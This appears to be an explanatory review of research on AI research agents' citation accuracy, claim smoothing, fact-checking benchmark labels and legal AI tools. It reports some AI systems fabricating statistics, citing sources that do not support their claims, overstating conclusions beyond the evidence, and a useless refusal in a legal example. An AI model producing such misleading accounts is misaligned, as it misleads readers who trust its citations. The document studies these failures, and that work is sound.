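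*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software extracted each claim with its citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. A citation failed the last test if the page contradicted the claim, did not contain the facts or left them uncertain. The table shows seven of the models.

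| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked and almost all led to relevant pages, but fewer than half of those pages supported the facts they were cited for. Readers who click a few links to see whether they look right would therefore trust GPT-5.4 far too much.

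Letting models search more made their citations less likely to support the facts they were cited for. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. For GPT-5.4, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 45.9% when the limit rose from 2 to 10, and to 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9% between limits of 2 and 150. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble keeping track of so much information.

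Part of the fall may come from the scoring. The software compared a claim with each cited page separately, so a sentence that took one fact from each of two pages would fail twice, although it would count as supported under citation recall. Reports that draw on more pages probably contain more such sentences. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model had not taken from that source.

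The comparison of models may also have used fewer than the 130 questions that Onweller and colleagues describe. The share of questions on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Percentages such as 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 questions but match 25 and 5 out of 30.

### Where the errors enter

A research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another. Typically, a searcher finds and shortens pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three leading open-source systems of this kind, using 20 questions.

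They began with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but lacked full support from their cited sources. They compared each one with the text that the orchestrator had received. If that text supported the sentence and the citations matched, the error must have come from an earlier model, so they repeated the comparison one step back. They sorted the errors into four types:

- *Hallucination*: the model's input does not fully support the sentence.
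- *Uncited input*: the input supports the sentence, but only with material that had no citation.
- *Uncited output*: the input had citations, but the model left them out.
- *Insufficient citations*: the model kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
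| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100.0% | 95% |

Low recall can result from poor citation or from fabrication. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources, so readers could not check those claims, though they were not necessarily false. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, repeatedly made up precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

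AI-Q's orchestrator introduced most of the errors in the final reports, even though it made mistakes in 30.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher model. Some of the researcher's mistakes never reached a report. The tracing method also stops at the first error it finds, so it attributes the error to the orchestrator whenever both models got a sentence wrong.

Models were much better at summarising one document than several. MS-Agent's single-document summaries were wrong only 0.9% of the time, while 62.0% of sentences in AI-Q's summaries of several search results contained mistakes. This suggested giving AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the sources in place of the researcher's notes. On 50 questions, this change raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no significant change in report quality. The standard errors on recall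 are three to four points, so chance may explain some of the gain in recall. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well as giving it extracts.

The verdicts in this study came from an AI judge, GPT-5 mini. It matched people's final verdicts on 76% of the 50 sentences that they also classified.

### Claim smoothing

A report can mislead even if every sentence has a citation that supports it. Suppose three towns adopt 20 mph limits. Injuries fall in the first, stay the same in the second, and fall in the third only on streets that also got speed bumps. An AI system reads about all three and writes "Lower limits reduce injuries", citing only the first town. A checker who compares the sentence with its source will find support, and will see the overstatement only by reading about the other two towns.

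*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this *smoothing*. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

They measured smoothing with a series of AI models. One model extracted each report's main conclusions, usually between four and eight, along with any hedges and conditions. For each conclusion, a *support agent* searched all the documents cited anywhere in the report for evidence in its favour. A *skeptic agent* searched the same documents for anything that contradicted, limited or qualified it. Another model grouped the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point could be compared directly. A judge, GPT-5, then scored the conclusion by how much it would have to change to represent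 the evidence fairly:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Revise the scope, certainty or comparison, but keep the central direction |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge's instructions distinguished between strong and weak claims. One good counterexample refutes "X always works", but isolated failures don't count against "X can work". The judge also had to ignore outside knowledge, so the score measures whether a conclusion fits the cited documents, not whether it is true.

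Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions that required combining many sources, drawn from four datasets. A claim that scores 3 or more is materially overstated, and one that scores 4 or more is severely distorted. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the datasets.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
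| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

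Every system materially overstated at least 22% of its claims on every dataset, and Gemini Deep Research overstated between 85% and 93%. Gemini also cited more documents than Luna, an average of 31 to 49 per report compared with 9 to 15, which gave the skeptic agent more places to find objections. That probably doesn't explain the gap, since within a single system the number of cited documents was almost unrelated to the score.

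Some smoothed claims combined results that nobody had tested together. One report concluded that three techniques for speeding up AI models would jointly keep delays under control, but the sources had only studied them separately. Other smoothed claims left out the conditions under which a result held, or described an open problem as solved. A report that said a method "fundamentally resolves" a difficulty, when the sources showed only that it helped, scored 5. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising tended to produce smoothed answers, perhaps because they push a model to choose one.

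Checking one citation at a time misses evidence against a claim because the checker stops after finding support. That evidence is usually in another document or elsewhere in the same one. For example, one report judged an approach to image generation more promising than a rival and cited a paper on a model called Emu3. In that paper, human raters preferred Emu3 to a rival model, SDXL, but Emu3 scored lower than SDXL in a table of benchmark results.

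The scores come from a model judge, GPT-5, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time, and the second researcher did so 58% of the time. But the first researcher agreed with only 62% of GPT-5's scores of 3 or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested as alternative judges, gave higher scores and exactly matched the first researcher's only 27% and 19% of the time.

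The judges' ranking of the systems is more reliable. The 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research, and all three judges ranked these systems in the same order as the researcher did. But the judges exaggerated the differences. The researcher's average scores for Luna and Gemini were 0.75 points apart, while the judges' were between 1.3 and 1.5 points apart.

Smoothing seems to happen partly because the systems read little of their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited on one dataset, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for a study's limitations.

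Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents and instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change was nearly as effective alone. Sonnet 5 still overstated 51% of its claims with only the full text and 44% with only the instructions.

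## Fact-checking benchmarks and the reliability of their labels

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well a person or program checks claims. A benchmark is a set of claims with recorded answers, called labels. A checker's score is the share of claims on which its verdict matches the label. The labels serve as ground truth, so mistakes in them distort the scores.

### How a fact-checking benchmark is made

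Some benchmark makers write their own claims by altering sentences from an encyclopedia, while others collect claims from politicians, scientific papers or chatbots. Those who start from a chatbot's answer have to split it into separate claims, and people and programs may split it differently. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) had human experts and two AI models check the same answer about acne treatment and possible pregnancy. The experts found 16 claims, and each model found 13.

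Benchmark makers also decide which evidence counts. In SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, each claim comes with the abstract of a paper, and the label records whether that abstract supports or refutes it. When labellers can search the whole web, the label records their best judgement of whether the claim is true. The labellers may be crowd workers, journalists or specialists. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that recent benchmarks with expert labels typically use only one or two experts per claim.

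The evidence neither supports nor refutes some claims, such as that the neighbouring town's 20 mph scheme paid for itself within a year. Benchmark makers can give such claims their own label, such as "not enough information". They can also merge them with false claims as "unsupported", which raises the score of a checker that gives this verdict whenever its search fails. Or they can leave these claims out, although a checker in real use would still meet them. Huang and colleagues merge them with false claims in their own benchmark, and leave them out when they test on SciFact.

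The standard for judging a claim correct has changed over time. FEVER (2018), an early large benchmark, labels a claim by whether sentences in Wikipedia support or refute it. AVeriTeC (2023) uses claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with evidence from the web. FActScore (2023) splits a long answer into short statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) checks such statements with Google searches, so a program generates the labels for each new answer a model writes.

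### Current factuality scores

Many current benchmarks consist of questions with short, known answers. A model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer, and the ranking of models depends on how the benchmark scores refusals.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests knowledge of subjects such as law, health, business and science. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. After a revision in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores understate the improvement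 since 2025.

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%. Its net score of 46 means it was wrong on about 22% and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher because the score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If it subtracted less than about half as much, Fable 5.1 would be ahead.

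*SimpleQA Verified* consists of 1,000 factual questions that Google selected and corrected from an earlier OpenAI set. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports the share of questions each model answers correctly, and since August 2026 it has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the scores partly measured willingness to guess. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

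*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages four tests: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, answering questions about images, and keeping to a supplied document. In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead with an average of 67.7%, including 85.6% with search and 78.9% from memory. The highest score on the image test was only 46.9%. The new leader's average is lower than the 68.8% Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, so the two averages are probably not directly comparable.

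### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 true-or-false claims, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A checker that is always right will disagree with all 100 wrong labels and score 90%. The table compares it with two checkers that each misjudge 80 claims. One makes 60 of its 80 mistakes on claims that the labellers also got wrong. The other's mistakes are independent of the labellers', so on average only 8 fall on mislabelled claims.

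| Checker | Matches with the 900 correct labels | Matches with the 100 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Shares many of the labellers' mistakes | 880 | 60 | 94.0% | 92% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 828 | 8 | 83.6% | 92% |

The second checker scores higher than the one that is always right, and ten points higher than another checker that is equally accurate. In general, let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *d* the share of claims that the checker misjudges, and *s* the share where the label and the checker are both wrong. The score is 1 − *e* − *d* + 2*s*. A perfect checker scores 1 − *e*, so an imperfect one beats it whenever 2*s* is greater than *d*, which happens when the labellers made more than half of the same mistakes. This could easily happen if the checker and the labellers relied on the same misleading sources,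 or if a similar AI model had helped to write the labels.

Re-examining the claims on which a checker and the labels disagree corrects only some of the label errors. The second checker disagrees with 60 labels, 40 of which are wrong. Correcting those 40 would raise its score to 98%, even further above its true accuracy of 92%, because the 60 mistakes it shares with the labels would remain.

This affects how to interpret the label errors that Huang and colleagues found in older benchmarks. Their AI checker's verdicts differed from the labels on 29 of 188 SciFact claims, and they judged that the abstract did not justify the label in 12 of those cases. One of the 12 was the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, which SciFact labels as true. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported a rare mutation in 0.7% of patients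 and 0.4% of other women. Later work treats that mutation as a risk factor.

Specialists compared the reasons for the other 17 labels with the AI checker's reasons, without knowing which were which. They could settle only 10 cases, and favoured the AI checker in 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that the AI checker's accuracy on SciFact was about 94.7%, not the 84.6% it had scored. This estimate is generous because it credits the AI checker with all 12 of the unjustified labels, although a label can be right even if the abstract doesn't support it. It also assumes that the specialists would have favoured the AI checker just as often in the cases they could not settle. Nobody re-examined the claims on which the AI checker and the labels agreed, so the review could only raise its score.

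Specialists relabelled 30 disputed sentences from ExpertQA, a benchmark of AI answers to specialists' questions, without seeing the original labels or the AI checker's verdicts. They agreed with the checker on 28. However, they could use AI tools, which might have made the same mistakes as the checker.

### Specialists tested on hidden answers

Huang and colleagues wanted reliable labels for AI-written research reports, in which a single sentence can take hours to check. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they had published on. AI research agents answered the questions, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so there were apparently only five students.

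The students checked about 40 sentences per report, mostly ones that were important to its argument or that an AI system had doubted. The test set has 621 sentences, including 143 with answers that the researchers already knew. They prepared these hidden sentences in two ways:

- *Altered sentences (120)*: The researchers took a real sentence, introduced an error and confirmed by hand that it was now wrong. In one case, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
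- *Sound sentences (23)*: They chose narrow claims with a citation, such as a specific statistic. A language model and then a person confirmed that the cited source supported the claim.

After the experiment, the researchers showed the students these sentences and explained how they had made them. The students agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

Working without AI verdicts, the students labelled only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly, although they reported high confidence. Their error rate on ordinary sentences could be well below 39%, because most of the hidden sentences were false. Someone who rejected every hidden sentence would have scored 84%. The students must have missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. They could have reached 60.8% by accepting 22 of the 23 sound sentences and catching 65 of the altered ones. With those error rates, they would be right about 84% of the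 time on a set in which 27% of sentences were unsupported, which was the share among the sentences that the researchers had not altered.

### How audit-then-score works

Huang and colleagues then had the students judge disputes instead of labelling from scratch. They call the procedure audit-then-score:

1. *First labels*: A student labels each sentence alone and records a reason.
2. *Challenge*: An AI checker labels the same sentences. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and a reason.
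3. *Audit*: The student compares the two recorded reasons, and accepts the challenge only if its reason is stronger.
4. *Score*: The researchers update the labels and score the AI checker against the new version.

They repeated steps 2 and 3 with two more AI checkers, each stronger than the one before. The students' accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The audits took relatively little of the students' time, with 65.5% going to the first labels and 5.7% to the final audit.

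*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account from Amazon, where several of the researchers work, attributes the improvement to a difference between the two tasks. A labeller has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor only has to compare two concrete cases.

### Whether auditors defer to persuasive models

Another possible explanation is that the students deferred to the AI checkers. Deferring to a checker that is usually right raises accuracy, but it also copies the checker's mistakes into the labels.

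Huang and colleagues reply with a breakdown of what happened to the hidden sentences. Converted from percentages to numbers of sentences, it looks like this:

| Student's first label | AI checker's verdict | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

Students kept 19 of the 23 correct labels that the AI checker challenged, and accepted its correction on 32 of the 40 wrong ones. They ended with 115 right answers, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the AI checker alone, so they were not simply deferring to it. The researchers had told them that both sets of verdicts contained errors, but not how good each AI checker was.

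However, 115 out of 143 is 80.4%, which matches the result of the first audit, so the breakdown seems to cover only the weakest of the three AI checkers. The later checkers probably gave more persuasive reasons for their mistakes as well as for their correct verdicts, and the breakdown doesn't measure how often students resisted those reasons.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. The procedure sends only disagreements to an auditor, so students corrected none of the 16 mistakes that the AI checker shared. Stronger checkers must have exposed some of them later, since only 13 hidden sentences were still wrong at the end.

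Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if an AI auditor agreed with the student. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit, but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

The audits may also have favoured the researchers' own AI checker, DeepFact-Eval, which served as the challenger in the last two. Against the final labels it scored 83.4%, compared with 69.1% for the best rival research agent and 55.9% for SAFE, all running on GPT-4.1. Some of that lead could come from mistakes or debatable readings that students accepted from DeepFact-Eval. But no rival beat it on the hidden sentences either, and those had fixed answers. SAFE scored below the roughly 60% that a checker would get by accepting every sentence. It relies on short search extracts and often rejected claims when it failed to find evidence for them.

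### How often professional fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers rarely reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, but they often differ over how false it is, and they mostly check different claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee et al., 2023) examined 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, and found 749 pairs of matching claims. The ratings differed in 228 pairs (30%), but after adjusting for minor differences, only one real conflict remained, over whether the politician Ben Carson had made a particular remark.

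Some ratings differ because the claims were worded differently. In an example from Penn State, Snopes found it true that five people died in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while PolitiFact found it false that only one person died that day. The matching software had treated these as the same claim, although the two verdicts are compatible. Ratings can also differ because one site checked a claim earlier than the other.

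Disagreement about degree is more common. A 2018 study by Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on 77 nearly identical claims. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, the two fact-checkers gave the same rating on a five-point scale to 49 of them, or 64%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. In an earlier version of the research, no claim received "true" from one site and "false" from the other, according to Poynter (2017). Headlines still reported that fact-checkers had given opposite ratings to 20% of claims, because the study had divided each scale in half and counted "half true" and "mostly false" as opposites.

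Agreement was lower in another study that The Washington Stand describes. Three fact-checkers rated the same 207 articles and were unanimous on 49.3% of them. An article can contain several claims, which makes it harder to give a single rating. Individual ratings may also vary more than published verdicts, which usually come from a team. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several fact-checkers struggled to explain exactly how they reach a verdict, and some mentioned gut feeling.

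The choice of claims affects a benchmark more than these disagreements do. The 749 pairs account for only about 7% of the articles that Lee and colleagues collected, so most claims had no second verdict to compare. Fact-checkers prefer checkable claims that are spreading widely, and most of the claims they choose turn out to be at least partly wrong. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 organisations rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims as true. On a benchmark with that mix, a program that called every claim untrue would score 92%. Two fact-checkers who each rated a random 8% of claims as true would give the same verdict on 85% of all claims, so a high rate of agreement can arise by chance.

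Benchmark makers also have to convert each organisation's ratings into common labels, which is difficult because one uses "half true", another awards "three Pinocchios", and Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica write a sentence or more instead. *VeriTaS* (2026) uses several AI models to score each claim from its fact-check, separately for truth and for missing context, on scales from −1 to +1. A correct but cherry-picked figure can then score well for truth and badly for context. The researchers discarded 318 claims on which the models' scores differed by more than one point. The roughly 36,000 they kept may still include claims that all the models scored wrongly in the same way.

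## Legal authority as a standard of correctness

A statement about the law is correct if the legal sources in force support it, and some of those sources outrank others. In the United States and other common-law countries, the main sources are enacted texts (such as statutes and court rules) and precedents, which are earlier decisions that a court must follow. The binding part of a precedent is its *holding*, the court's answer to the legal question it had to decide. A higher court's holding binds the courts below it. In civil-law countries such as France, earlier decisions generally carry less formal weight, so a checker must know what counts as law locally.

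Most of the errors in the table below come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), an audit of AI legal research tools. The British Columbia example is a hypothetical from *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate legal AI.

| The answer depends on | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Enacted text | Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. |
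| Precedent | It gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. |
| Hierarchy of courts | It claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law. |
| Jurisdiction | A system treats a California trial court's order as controlling in a housing dispute in British Columbia. |
| Date | LexisNexis's tool applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. |
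| Procedural stage | It presented a trial court's standard for awarding lawyers' fees as the standard for changing an award on appeal. |

### Three kinds of legal claim

A legal claim can be about what a text says, which rule governs a given set of facts, or how a court should decide a question the law leaves open. One question from the audit that involves all three is whether employees punished for helping to expose a fraud have six years to sue their employer under the False Claims Act, a US statute against defrauding the government. The Act sets a six-year limit for lawsuits under one of its sections, and that section also lets these employees sue.

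Anyone can read the Act and confirm that it contains the six-year limit. It was harder to say which limit governed a particular employee's lawsuit in 2004, because the federal appeals courts disagreed, so the answer depended on where the employee sued. The question of how the Supreme Court should resolve the disagreement was open, and both sides had respectable arguments.

In 2005 the Court held in *Graham County v. Wilson* that the wording was ambiguous and that the closest state time limit applied instead. Congress amended the Act in 2010 to set a three-year limit. An answer key for this question therefore needs to include the date as of which its answer is correct. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, flagged the law in the audit's question as outdated and cited the amended section. The audit's own citation for the case is wrong, as it leads to a later decision in the same lawsuit on a different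 point.

### Whether open questions have right answers

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have a core of clear cases and an uncertain fringe. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Hart held that existing law does not dictate an answer in the fringe, so the judge has to choose one. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Putting a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial does not obviously break the rule, although the truck is certainly a vehicle.

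On Hart's view, an answer key should mark the 2004 question "unsettled" and perhaps list defensible answers. A system that confidently gave one answer would have been wrong to do so, even if the Supreme Court later agreed with it. The entry would change in 2005 because the law changed, though the old entry was correct at the time.

Ronald Dworkin replied that judges remain bound by principles when no rule settles a case, and that there is usually a right answer even if lawyers disagree about it. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case about a young man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin compares judges to novelists writing a chain novel,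 in which each new chapter has to fit the earlier ones and make the whole as good as it can be. Hart later answered that principles can also conflict, and that a judge may still have to choose between them.

If Dworkin is right, the 2004 question had a correct answer in 2004. Two experts who gave opposite answers could not both be right, and the Supreme Court could have got it wrong. But no procedure would prove which expert was right, so the answer key would contain somebody's best judgement, and graders would have to assess the arguments behind each answer.

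In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". An answer key based on this definition would record what a named court decided, and a system would answer with a probability. This suits clients who mainly want to know whether they will win, but most legal questions never reach a court, so the key would not cover them. Hart objected that the definition makes no sense for a judge, who is not trying to predict their own ruling when they ask what the law requires.

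The entry is the same under all three views when the rule is clear and the courts follow it. For open questions, "unsettled" is the easiest entry to defend, because experts can agree that a question is open without agreeing on its answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz use this label when valid sources conflict or no controlling source resolves the question.

### Legal warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging an AI system's legal claims by their *warrant*, a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. An authority warrants a claim if it meets five conditions:

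- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current on the date in question.
- It has the legal status that the system gives it, so a dissent does not appear as a ruling.

Only *consequential* claims need a warrant. These are claims that might change what a user does, such as a statement about a filing deadline.

In their main example, a user loses a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs on 1 May 2026 and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and does give 30 days to appeal in civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency, such as the department, is a party.

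The 30-day period would run until Monday 1 June, because the 30th day is a Sunday. But the user has until 30 June, so someone who asked in mid-June might give up a valid appeal. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

Reading the cited rule might not expose this mistake, because the answer leaves out a second rule. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, calls this an error of omission. New York's courts now have a model rule requiring people to "carefully review" filings they prepare with AI, but Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot catch omissions even in principle, since the reviewer would have to redo the research.

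A legal argument can be warranted even if the court rejects it. Lawyers often ask a court to extend or change the law, and Taranukhin and Shwartz count such an argument as warranted if it describes current law accurately, presents the change as a proposal and discloses contrary authority. They separately score whether the system responded suitably, for example by narrowing its answer, asking for a missing fact or declining to answer.

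To try out their labels, they wrote six questions and three short answers to each. One answer stated a default rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the law supported, with conditions or a request for facts. The table shows how many of each type passed, according to the labels published with the answers.

| Type of answer | Any source is real and on topic | Claims are warranted | Response is suitable |
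|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Careful answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

No AI system wrote these answers, so the counts do not measure how often models go wrong. The researchers designed the default answers to cause problems, and most did. The exercise shows that the labels measure different things. For example, a refusal can be fully warranted because it claims almost nothing, but useless to the person asking. Two of the default answers passed the first column without naming any source, so a pass there can mean little.

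Nobody has yet shown that warrant labels are reliable when several lawyers apply them to real output. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. They accept that their case would weaken if warrant scores rarely led to different conclusions from existing measures.

### Tests of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024 the main legal publishers advertised AI tools that searched their databases before answering, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in spring 2024 with 202 questions, registered in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

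Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without document retrieval. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. When a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original labels, the two sets of labels agreed on 85.4%, so the percentages for each tool are approximate.

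These results are now out of date. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*, an article on the legal research site LLRX, notes that the audit did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or the CoCounsel product that Westlaw's owner released that August.

Results from later tests are mixed. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions from law firms to three specialist products and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the cited authority for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for practising lawyers who worked without generative AI. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

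The lawyers' shorter answers sometimes left out points that the reference answers included, so the lawyers were not necessarily wrong more often. The products were not a random sample, because vendors could withdraw before publication. All the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for comparing the laws of all 50 states, including those from the market leaders, Westlaw and Lexis, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped build, scored 83%. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they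 gave the other tools. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50.

The answer key came from a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers take more than six months to compile. Afane and colleagues read the statutes behind all 181 cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the key's was no. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the lawyers had missed a provision. Correcting those entries raised STARA's score to 92%.

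As with the fact-checking benchmarks, a review of disagreements does not catch shared mistakes. The researchers also did not rescore the commercial tools, whose scores could rise or fall. For example, the key had missed five states with programmes or laws that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. Lexis+ AI had found two of the five, so correcting the key would give it two more right answers and three more wrong ones.

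Some of the remaining errors came from vague questions. The benchmark did not specify whether expired provisions counted. Michigan's code, for example, still contains a formula based on weekly wages that applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The correction for Minnesota also involved some judgement, because the researchers counted a programme with a different name that they considered equivalent.

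These tests differed so much in their questions and scoring that their results do not show whether legal tools have improved since 2024. Williams adds that existing studies do not measure how serious the errors are or how easily a lawyer would catch them. The errors still reach courts. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

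### Citators

Lawyers check whether a case is still good law with a *citator*, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and marks any that undermined it. The best known in the United States are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw. Bloomberg sells a third, BCite. A red flag in KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point. That may not be the point a lawyer needs, so Vanderbilt University's research guide tells readers to read the later decisions themselves.

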